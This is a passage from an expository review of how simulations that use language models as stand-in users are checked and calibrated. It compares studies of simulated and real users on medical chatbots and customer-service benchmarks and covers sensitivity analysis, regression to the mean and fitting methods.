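Morris results depend on the range chosen for each parameter, since a parameter with too narrow a range will appear to have little effect. *Hybrid metapopulation agent-based epidemiological models for efficient insight on the individual scale* (2024) used educated guesses for the ranges of people's movements in its epidemic model. To reduce random error, the study averaged 112 runs at each setting. It computed 40 elementary effects per parameter, which took 4,480 runs for each parameter and another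 4,480 for the starting points. It also included two dummy parameters that influence nothing, so any effect they appeared to have was leftover noise. Biswas's analysis includes a similar check, a learning rate that the main model never uses, and its effect was zero, as it should be.

According to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), modellers often skip sensitivity analysis, or do only part of it, for models that need a lot of computation. They do so because the analysis takes many runs. One COVID-19 study needed more than 10,000 simulations to cover two to four of its 14 parameters.

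### When different rules give the same result

A simulation can match a known figure for the wrong reason. Over-reliance is 28% if users check 90% of answers and catch 80% of the errors they check, but also if they check 80% and catch 90%. If 28% is the only human figure, fitting the parameters to human data can't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because a stronger warning that got everyone to check would leave over-reliance at 20% in the first case and 10% in the second. The team needs another observation to tell them apart, such as how often users open a source.

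The same problem arises with whole rules, so *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends comparing several candidate mechanisms. A *SocioVerse2* study of housing in Chicago made such a comparison. The researchers took the city's 2010 census pattern, moved 15% of simulated households at random, and let the population sort itself for 15 steps. They measured segregation with an index that is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same mix and 1 when two groups share no neighbourhood. The Black–White index was 0.835 in the census and about 0.72 after the shuffle. Households played by a language model raised it to 0.782. A classic rule, under which households move if too few neighbours are like them, raised it to 0.788, and a rule that weighs several features of a neighbourhood raised it to 0.839.

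On the Black–White index alone, the language model does no better than rules a few lines long. The Asian–White index separates them more clearly: the language-model households ended at 0.435, against 0.434 in the census, while the rule that had done best on the Black–White index overshot. But when the researchers lifted their limits on household moves in a test on part of the city, the language-model households overshot too, so the close match was partly due to those limits.

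The usual defence of a simulation is that it matches several known patterns at once, and this works to the extent that rival rules would fail to match them. Biswas checks three patterns. Agents who see a poor AI's errors end with less trust than agents who don't (0.497 against 0.534), and a good AI raises trust from 0.375 to 0.871. Both effects match the direction found in experiments on people, although almost any model in which agents learn from experience would produce the rise. The third pattern, that social influence makes checking collapse, adds little support because the extra term in the utility of accepting was included to produce it. Biswas presents all three as qualitative plausibility checks, not as calibration.

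### A simulator that hits its own targets

The word "calibration" can also hide the difference between verification and validation. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory simulator at Siemens that produces data for testing AI agents. Under the heading of simulation calibration, the paper compares configured targets with the results of 30-day runs over ten seeds. The aerospace factory averaged 8.0 orders a day against a target of 8, and had defect reports on 5.1% of operations against a target of about 5%.

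These numbers show that the program behaves as configured, which is called verification. If the target had been 8 orders and the output 6, the program would have had a bug. The comparison involves no real factory, and Chethan explicitly makes no claim that the simulation matches any specific production line.

This was enough for Chethan's purpose, which was to test whether an AI agent looks up the right records when someone asks about, for example, the bonding station. When the agent was free to type any identifier, it invented one in 31 of 72 queries, and often got an empty result that it took to mean there was no problem. To count such errors, the researcher needs to know what the database contains, and it doesn't matter much whether a real factory has the same defect rate. A claim about how many defects a real factory will have would need real factory data. Similarly, if a team sets a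 simulation to contain 30% hurried users, finding 30% in the simulation is no evidence about how many real users are in a hurry.

### Giving a synthetic population a known structure

Verification is harder when language models play the users, because a model may ignore part of its description, whereas a rule-based program has to use the number that represents an agent's trust. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that even the best simulated users of the time struggled to stick to their assigned goals. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a check in which another language model compares each simulated conversation with the real conversation it is based on. The checking model looks for drift from the user's goal and for dropped requirements, such as the output language. It also marks each of the user's criteria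 for judging the work as followed, violated or never triggered. This model can make mistakes too, so the team should also read a sample of the conversations.

Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, ran a similar test on a whole population. The study used an invented Italian town, Montelago, whose 120 residents each had a score from 1 to 10 for trust in the municipality. Forty had low trust, 40 medium and 40 high. The language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received each resident's demographic profile and a short life story, but not the score. One story described a factory worker who had reported a gas leak near a school and waited four days for a response.

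Each resident rated the municipality's handling of the water network, read a notice, reacted to it three times over a simulated day, and gave the ratings again. Every resident started fresh in each of seven conditions: a strongly positive notice, an exact repeat of it, a weakly positive notice, a rewritten version of the weak one, a strongly negative notice, a notice about a neighbourhood festival, and no notice at all. Degli Esposti preregistered seven criteria and ran the whole simulation at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much the model's wording varies.

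| Criterion | Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Correlation of hidden trust with stated trust before the notice | Above 0.80 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Stability | Lowest correlation of stated trust between any two conditions, before the notice | Above 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Noise | Average difference in trust change between the positive notice and its repeat | Below 0.5 points | 0.01 to 0.12 |
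| Specificity | Difference in trust change between the festival notice and no notice | Below 0.5 points | At most 0.06 |
| Sensitivity | Average trust changes follow the expected order | None in numbers | +0.16 to +0.29 for the positive notice, about −1.7 for the negative one |
| Ordering | Rank agreement with the expected order (Kendall's τ) | p below 0.10 | 0.60 (p = 0.136) with the original order; 0.90 to 1.00 with the revised one |
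| Receipt | Change in how adequate residents find their information, compared with no notice | Any difference | Smallest gap 0.26 at the lowest temperature |

Degli Esposti counts all seven criteria as passed, but they don't deserve equal weight. The fidelity result is solid, since the model had to recover the hidden trust score from a life story. Ratings of information adequacy correlated less strongly with their hidden scores (0.76 at the lowest temperature). The receipt criterion could hardly fail, because two averages are almost never exactly equal.

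The ordering criterion failed in its original form. The weakly positive notice, which said that technical evaluations were under way and no timeline was available, lowered trust by about half a point. Degli Esposti wrote a new weak notice and moved the old one down the expected order to match its observed rank, so some of the near-perfect agreement that followed is built in. The test is also fragile with so few conditions. The published averages at the lowest temperature would pass with the original six conditions (τ = 0.73, p = 0.056) if the expected order put "no notice" ahead of the festival notice, as the revised order does. The averages for those two conditions differ by 0.025 points.

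The population also responds much more clearly to bad news than to good. At the lowest temperature, the strongly positive notice raised trust by only 0.2 points more than no notice did. Chance could plausibly produce a gap that size, because differences between repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the 120 residents, which gives a standard error of about 0.13. Some of that spread reflects differences between residents, since the standard deviation was about 0.8 when Degli Esposti gave the same notice to three residents 20 times each.

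Degli Esposti thinks the simulation succeeded with the weak notice by catching a flaw that its designer had missed. That may be right, since the notice does read as dismissive. But the result would look the same if the language model interpreted vague wording as bad news more readily than people do. Only a test with human readers could settle the question, and Degli Esposti says the study establishes nothing about any real population.

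The design also suits the company's warning. The team could give simulated users hidden levels of trust and test whether their behaviour matches those levels. It could run the same warning twice to measure the noise, and add a placebo message such as "Answers now load faster". If over-reliance falls as much with the placebo as with the warning, the simulated users are reacting to any banner, whatever it says.

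### Changing the prompt and repeating the run

Degli Esposti varied the temperature but not the way the prompts presented the residents, which can matter far more. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The players always had the same persona, which was strategic and out to maximise its payoff. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when a plain paragraph described this persona, but 23.0% of the time when a descriptive bullet list did. Each figure averages 30 runs, and the 95% interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points. A researcher who had tried only one of these formats would have reported either very high or very low cooperation, and the statistics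 would have looked good in both cases.

The change of format moved cooperation by 27 points on average when the model played against fixed strategies, such as one that always cooperates, compared with 75 when two copies of the model played each other. One of the other three models did the opposite, responding less to the format when it played a copy of itself. A team whose simulated users talk to each other therefore can't rely on prompt checks it ran on each user alone.

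An earlier position paper by the same researchers, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argues that stronger claims need more extensive audits. A result that only suggests a hypothesis should at least not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens also needs checks on memory, interaction rules and measurements, and a claim about an intervention needs the most checks. This is sensible, but a stable result can still be inaccurate, since a simulation can be wrong in the same way under every prompt.

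To test the warning, the team might word its descriptions of the trusting, sceptical and hurried users in six different ways and run 10,000 simulated users with each wording. Suppose over-reliance changes by −12, −9, −14, −3, −11 and +1 percentage points, an average of −8, and each result has a sampling interval of about 2 points either way. If the team had tried only the wording that gave −12, it would have reported an interval of −14 to −10, which excludes three of the other five results. Rerunning that wording with new seeds would not have shown how much the result depends on the wording. The team should report all six results and read the transcripts behind the +1, where the simulated users may have misunderstood the warning.

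Testing six wordings is practical when each user sees one answer, but larger simulations are harder to test. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), which found that changes to the prompts altered the results of a simulated epidemic, warns that a full analysis can require too much computation to be practical. That study used 4,480 runs per parameter with the Morris method. One run of the Chicago study took about 275,000 calls to a language model, so testing a single parameter the same way would take about 1.2 billion calls. In practice, a team has to choose a few changes that it thinks are most likely to overturn the result, preferably with help from someone who wants to disprove it.

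### Comparing two branches of one run

When simulated users learn over weeks, two separate runs can drift apart before the intervention even starts. *SocioVerse2* avoids this by branching. The program runs the simulation once and records every action. To test an intervention at step $t^*$, it replays the recorded actions up to that point without calling the language model again, then continues in two branches, one with the intervention and one without. The effect on an outcome $Y$ at a later step $t$ is

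$$\Delta_t = Y(E'_t) - Y(E_t),$$

where $E'_t$ and $E_t$ are the states of the simulated world with and without the intervention. For the warning, both branches would contain the same users with the same four weeks of good and bad answers behind them.

After the split, however, the language model samples new replies in both branches, so they would diverge even without a warning. The team can measure this divergence by running two branches without the warning. If those differ by 3 points after a month, a 3-point difference between a branch with the warning and one without it is not evidence that the warning had an effect.

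*SocioVerse2* calls the differences between branches "simulation-internal contrasts" and says that claims about real causal effects need external validation. Branching removes differences in the users' past, but if the language model responds more strongly to warnings than people do, that error stays in the result.

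## How results with simulated users compare with results with real people

The checks so far involved no real users, but a few research groups have given people and simulated users the same tasks with the same AI system. Three of the larger comparisons cover medical advice and customer service. In all three, results were better on average with simulated users than with real people.

### Patients and a medical chatbot

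The widest gap comes from a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Each participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.

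When the models worked from the full scenario without a human user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

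The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model, which received the scenario and the two questions, talked to the same chatbots, and answered. They ran this simulation ten times per scenario with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, which was at least 26 and 13 percentage points more often than the human participants.

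The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did, so the conversations after the first added almost no information. Ten people who each had a 43% chance of being right, the average in the trial, would all be right or all be wrong about once in 260 tries.

Besides being too optimistic, the simulation barely showed which scenarios were hard for people. Bean and colleagues describe the relationship between simulated and human accuracy as weak. They report regression slopes, which give the rise in human accuracy for each point of simulated accuracy. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only the first was clearly above zero. For relevant conditions, they ranged from −0.17 to −0.01. Slopes don't measure how closely the points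 follow the line, and each line rests on ten scenarios, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, nobody could have used these simulated patients to identify the dangerous scenarios.

The conversations with real people went wrong in two places. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, compared with about 95% when given the full scenario, so users were not passing on all the information the chatbots needed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user's opening message left out part of that information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

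Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. A chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots' inconsistency made the choice harder. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

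A simulated patient can avoid both problems because it has the whole scenario in its prompt and has enough medical knowledge to recognise the right suggestion. This explanation fits Bean and colleagues' numbers, but they didn't test it.

The trial has its own limits. The participants were playing patients and were not actually ill or frightened, and the researchers added the simulated patients after preregistering the human study. Because there was no simulated control group, the simulation could not have shown that people did no better with the chatbot than without it, which is the most important result for anyone deciding whether to release such a chatbot.

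### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the retail tasks from *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark in which Mei Davis returns her water bottle. They began by changing only the language model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the customer-service agent throughout, the success rate on 115 tasks was:

- 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer
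- 67.8% with GPT-4o
- 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking
- 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5

A team that switched simulators between two releases could therefore report a gain of nearly 9 points for an agent that had not changed. Each figure averages only three runs, and the newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, so the exact spread is uncertain. The difference between two conditions may change less from one simulator to another than a single score does. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with a simulated human, the human's participation improved results under every simulator model tested, though by different amounts. The study had no real participants, so it could not determine which amount was right.

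Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The US participants spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English and came from three age bands. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

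The study's main measure is calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with real people across difficulty levels. The gaps were widest at two of the six levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. At the fourth level, it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers and 39.0% of participants. Weighted equally, these gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points give an error of 25.9 points. The average success rates over the two levels, 30% with simulated customers and 34.9% with participants, differ by only about 5 points because the gaps are in opposite directions and partly cancel. Over all six levels, with each weighted by its share of the human conversations, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points.

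Calibration error differed by dialect, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. Among people over 55, the gap in success was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The standard simulated customer gives one success rate for both groups, so a team testing with it would not discover that its agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse.

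Adding a nationality to the prompt did not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers gave the simulated customers Indian names and placed them in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40.0%. With real people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A team that studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution and pay too little attention to customers who misunderstand the agent or give it incomplete information. "Customer at fault" is a slightly odd category, though, because in this benchmark it can mean that a participant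 strayed from a script, and customers outside the study don't have one.

### How much of the gap comes from the sorting

The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then used the number of successes both to assign the task's difficulty level and as its simulated success rate. This produces calibration error even when nothing is wrong with the simulation, because of regression to the mean. An agent that failed a task all five times may have been unlucky. If its long-run success rate on the task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row 33% of the time. On a fresh attempt, tasks in the "0%" level will therefore tend to go better and those in the "100%" level worse, whoever plays the customer.

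A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the long-run success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected long-run rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{7}.$$

For the six levels this gives 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% and 86% instead of the study's 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, an average gap of 8.6 points. With only three tasks at each level, luck in the choice of tasks raises the expected error to about 11 points. So real users who behaved exactly like the simulated ones could easily have produced an error that large. The study found errors of 15.1 points for US participants and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

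The assumption of an even spread is crude, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. A spread that fits the success rates Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o (61% for one try and 25% for succeeding on all eight tries) gives an expected error of about 10.

The same calculation casts doubt on a smaller finding. Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the tasks, and 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But assuming an even spread, five new runs with the old prompt would also have moved about 11 tasks.

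Regression to the mean doesn't explain all of the findings. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50.0%, against 45.2% for US participants, and sorting the tasks this way shouldn't lower the average. At the fourth level, regression to the mean would lower 60% to about 57%, not to 39.0%, though that level has only three tasks, so its result could be misleading. The difference between dialects is the most reliable result, because both groups did tasks from the same set of 18, sorted in the same way. An inexpensive way to correct the other results would be to keep the difficulty levels, run the simulated customers again, and compare people with the new scores.

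### An index for 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from March 2026, covers more tasks and many more simulators. Three separate groups, totalling 451 people, worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and 31 language models played the same customers. The study summarises each model in a User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores measure how closely the model matches people in communication style, giving out information, handling clarification, and reacting to the agent's errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how well the model's ratings of the agent agree with people's in a survey after each conversation.

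The behaviour scores average many small comparisons. If a feature has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 48. The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores, while the three groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, reached 92.9. DeepSeek-V3.1's four scores for behaviour were 45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6, and it scored 87.8 for calibration and 74.3 for ratings.

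Simulated customers behave noticeably differently from people. People wrote messages of one or two words in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, in the same position, apologised and offered the agent something else to do. Simulated customers like this make the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

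More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The index rose from 58.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 70.9 for GPT-5.1, but it fell from 73.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 59.9 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58.4 for Claude Opus 4. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, and a more capable assistant has more of these habits, which real customers lack. Capability still matters, because a simulator has to remember its task and keep to its role. When the customers were played by four models that researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, the agent's success rate was lower than with real people. The study attributes this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

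The index is a useful list of differences, but a team shouldn't choose a simulator by its total score. The equal weights are arbitrary, and some of the features are rough, such as counting dashes to measure formality. A model can also do well on one component and badly on another. GPT-5.1 came closest to people in its reactions to errors, but its calibration error was 0.331. MiniMax-M2.5 ranked in the middle of the table with a total of 67.4, but its calibration error was only 0.088, close to the 0.069 difference between two groups of people. A team that wants to predict success rates would do better with MiniMax-M2.5 than with most of the models ranked above it.

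For the human data behind the 63.6%, the researchers had a language model check each participant's conversation for reasonable effort and kept only those that passed. The model wrongly rejected six of 40 conversations that a researcher had judged acceptable. Removing careless participants makes sense in an experiment, but some real customers are careless, and the gap for them may be larger.

The benchmark also uses an automatic check, rather than the customer's judgment, to decide whether the agent succeeded. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Even a perfectly calibrated simulator would only predict the result of this check, which is a poor measure of whether customers think the agent succeeded.

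### Do simulated users make the system look better or worse?

The Sim2Real study describes simulated customers as an "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison published in October, helps to reconcile these findings. It had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play *τ-bench* customers for an agent running on GPT-5.5. The table compares the averages.

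| Comparison | AI system tested | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, relevant condition | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Bean and colleagues, right action | The same | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, 18 tasks, US participants | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Sim2Real study, 165 tasks | GPT-5.2 | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
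| Phan and colleagues, three leading models | GPT-5.5 | 82.4% to 84.4% | 63.6% |

On average, the two customer-service studies agree, but they differ on the hardest tasks, where the success rate was 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with real people. Regression to the mean accounts for about 14 of those 31 points and the rest comes from three tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that simulation underestimates success on hard tasks in general.

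Simulated users can also err in the other direction. When Phan and colleagues used small Qwen3.5 models without special training as customers, the agent's success rate was about 15 to 16 points lower than with human customers. A capable assistant model cooperates too much, which raises the success rate, while a weak one makes mistakes that lower it. The direction of the error seems to depend on which fault dominates. The two faults can also cancel, so that a simulator gives the right success rate even though the agent fails for different reasons than it would with real people.

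No standard correction would work for all these studies, because the overstatement was 5 points in one, up to 14 in another and at least 26 in a third. The gap of 19 to 21 points in the last row is also not a clean measure of overstatement, because the human figure of 63.6% is identical to the one in the Sim2Real study, where the agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure for their GPT-5.5 agent, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

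### Sounding human is not the same as predicting outcomes

The obvious remedy is to make simulated users sound more like people, and they now do so well enough that observers can't tell them apart. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding assistants, four annotators compared sessions with real and simulated programmers and mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

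But a more convincing imitation may not predict outcomes any better. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested several ways of simulating the customers from 483 of the human conversations in the Sim2Real study. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator, the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* came closest to passing as human to a judge model. But they produced a success rate 22 percentage points away from the human rate of 61%, compared with 9 points for the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which has no persona. The ordinary prompt was also more accurate than those personas with both of the other simulator models.

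Kantharuban and Mueller's method turns a recorded conversation into written instructions about the customer's style and behaviour. With the two stronger simulator models, the overall success rate was 9 to 12 points away from the rate with real customers. With a small Llama model, the gap was 35 points. They also tested how well a simulated customer's success or failure matched that of the person it imitated on the same task. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their best result was 0.62. A simulator can therefore come within 12 points of the overall success rate and still predict poorly which conversations will fail.

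One reason may be that language models have too much knowledge. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses a simulator to write the user's next message in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants. The study compares cases where the assistant challenged the user's stated opinion with cases where it endorsed it. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour much less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request. Whether it disputed the assistant depended far more on whether the assistant was wrong. A second GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. In an exploratory part of the study, telling the main simulator to limit its knowledge also restored much of the missing reaction.

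Users can over-rely on a wrong answer only if they don't notice the error. A simulated user who recognises it will reject the answer with or without the company's warning, so the 40% and the 28% could both be too low. The team could find out how serious the problem is by asking its simulated users the same factual questions directly, since any question they answer correctly is a poor test of over-reliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) examines over-reliance by repeating a human reliance experiment with simulated users.

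### Where simulation came close

A simulator that Phan and colleagues built for the purpose has matched real users' success rates most closely so far. They trained a fairly small model on 21 million examples from human conversations, then on chats in which people explained why they wrote each message. Finally, they rewarded it for 13 awkward habits found in real users, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, or adding requirements after the assistant has made progress. Its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people. It scored only 52 out of 100 for communication style, below GPT-5.5, so it predicted outcomes well without sounding especially human. The possible mismatch between agents affects this result too, and the comparison would be worth repeating with new participants.

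In some cases, simulations have ranked systems much as people do, even though the simulated users behaved differently from people. For *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people used three AI assistants in a cooking simulator and ranked them. The benchmark's quality score agreed with 78.5% of their pairwise preferences, although its simulated users talked to the assistants far more often than people did. This gives some support to using simulations to claim that one design is better than another. But three assistants make only three pairs, and if one assistant was plainly worse, most of the agreement would come from the two easy comparisons that include it.

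In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulated users and then asked people which assistant they preferred. Differences between the assistants that appeared with people also appeared when the researchers tested each assistant on simulators it had not trained with. A team that develops its product against one simulator should therefore at least test it against another.

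Other close matches are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot-control agent asked its user to clarify which object to find. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a human user and 29 of 50 with a simulated one, although the human's answers averaged 4 words and the simulator's 30. The difference is 4 percentage points, but with so few tasks its 95% interval runs from about −15 to 23, which is wide enough to include a gap as large as the one in the Sim2Real study.

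*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs to be read with even more care. Forty people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400. Digital twins of the participants, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repeated the tasks. Sun and colleagues report that the twins matched people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The twins bought something in 76 of 80 sessions, but every participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have matched them all.

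The twins did badly where people differed from one another. A twin chose the same product as its participant in only 1.3% of cases. Conversations were about equally long, at 1.9 messages for people and 2.1 for twins, but the twins looked at more recommended products and asked more follow-up questions. They also rarely complained, whereas one participant was annoyed that Rufus had mistaken their gender and suggested the wrong clothes. The paper contradicts itself on whether people or twins preferred Rufus to ordinary search. The twins might still be useful for checking that a shopper can get through the process, but not for predicting what anyone will buy.

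### Old models and shared participants

Every AI system in these comparisons has since had successors, and the medical results are the oldest. Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, so their percentages do not measure how current chatbots perform. The pattern may still hold, because the models alone could already name a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, and more medical knowledge could have added only about 5 points. Any larger improvement has to come from the conversation, for example if the chatbot asks about symptoms the patient forgot to mention. Newer chatbots may well do this better, but only a new trial with people can show by how much.

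The calibration error of simulated users has changed little across generations of general-purpose models. In the Sim2Real study it was 0.206 for GPT-4o and 0.210 for GPT-5, and Phan and colleagues measured 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Waiting for the next general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to help much, though training a model specifically to play users may. The gap between success rates with real and simulated users could also shrink without the simulated users becoming more realistic, because both rates will approach 100% as agents improve.

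The human evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. Kantharuban and Mueller reused the conversations from the Sim2Real study, and Phan and colleagues appear to have done the same. All three comparisons found that assistant models simulate customers poorly, but they rest largely on the same 451 people, who were recruited online in the United States and paid to act as customers with assigned problems.

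## Matching the simulated population to the real one

If simulated users know too much or cooperate too readily, a team can try parameter calibration, which means adjusting the simulation's settings and the shares of its user types until the output matches human data. In a rule-based population, the settings are numbers such as the checking rate. In a language-model population, they include the prompt's wording, the choice of model and the personal details given to the model.

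### From human data to a held-out test

The team first chooses human data, ideally from people using the product itself. Suppose the company observes 400 users of the current assistant, which shows no warning, as each gets one wrong answer. Of these, 44% accept the answer and 70% open a source to check it.

Next, the team chooses which features of the data the simulation must match. Conversation length is easy to match but has little to do with over-reliance, so the two percentages are better choices. The team needs at least as many features as adjustable settings, and preferably more. It then fits the settings and tests the result on data it did not use for fitting.

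Which data to hold back for testing depends on the claim. If the team sets aside 100 of the 400 users at random, the test shows only that the simulation can predict similar users in the same weeks, without a warning. A claim about a new warning calls for a harder test, such as predicting how people responded to last year's warning. A simulation can look much better than it is when tested on familiar material. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people.

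The test also needs a simple baseline. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) compares a language model with a baseline chosen before training. Imam, whose company sells the resulting platform, fine-tuned the model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for population groups in about 40 European countries. The baseline formula takes the national result and adds the group's typical difference from it. Imam measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On 278 held-out questions, almost all from survey families used in training, the model's error was 4.5%, against 5.1% for the formula.

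On surveys conducted after the underlying language model was released, however, an even simpler method had a lower error than the fine-tuned model. Adding each group's last known gap to the new national figure gave an error of 4.05%, against 4.58% for the fine-tuned model. Most of these questions repeated earlier ones, which favours the simpler method. The company's equivalent would be to assume that the new warning works as well as last year's. If the simulation can't predict the effects of past warnings more accurately than that assumption does, the team might as well use last year's figure.

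### Three ways to fit

The *simulated method of moments* looks for the single best setting. A moment here is a summary figure, such as an average or a share. The team runs the simulation at some setting $\theta$, computes the same figures for simulated users as it has for real ones, and adds up the squared gaps:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_j \left(\frac{m_j^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - m_j^{\text{human}}}{s_j}\right)^2.$$

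Here $s_j$ is the standard error of human figure $j$, so a gap counts for more when the human figure is precise. An optimiser then varies $\theta$ until $J$ is as small as possible. (A fuller version also allows for human figures that are correlated with each other.)

In the rule-based warning study, over-reliance is $1 - kv$, where $k$ is the catch rate and $v$ is the checking rate. The modeller first set $k$ to 80% and $v$ to 75%, which makes over-reliance 40%, 4 points below the real figure, and checking 5 points too high. With 400 users, the standard errors are about 2.5 and 2.3 points, so $J$ is about 7.4. Lowering $v$ to 70% brings $J$ to zero. This match is not evidence that the rules are right, because two settings can usually be adjusted to match two figures whatever the rules are. Comparing a third figure, such as acceptance on hard questions, could reveal a mismatch.

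*Approximate Bayesian computation* looks for every setting that the data allow:

1. Give each setting a range of plausible values, with probabilities if some are more likely than others.
2. Draw a random combination of values and run the simulation.
3. Keep the combination if the simulated figures are within a chosen tolerance of the human ones.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The spread of the kept combinations shows how uncertain each setting still is.

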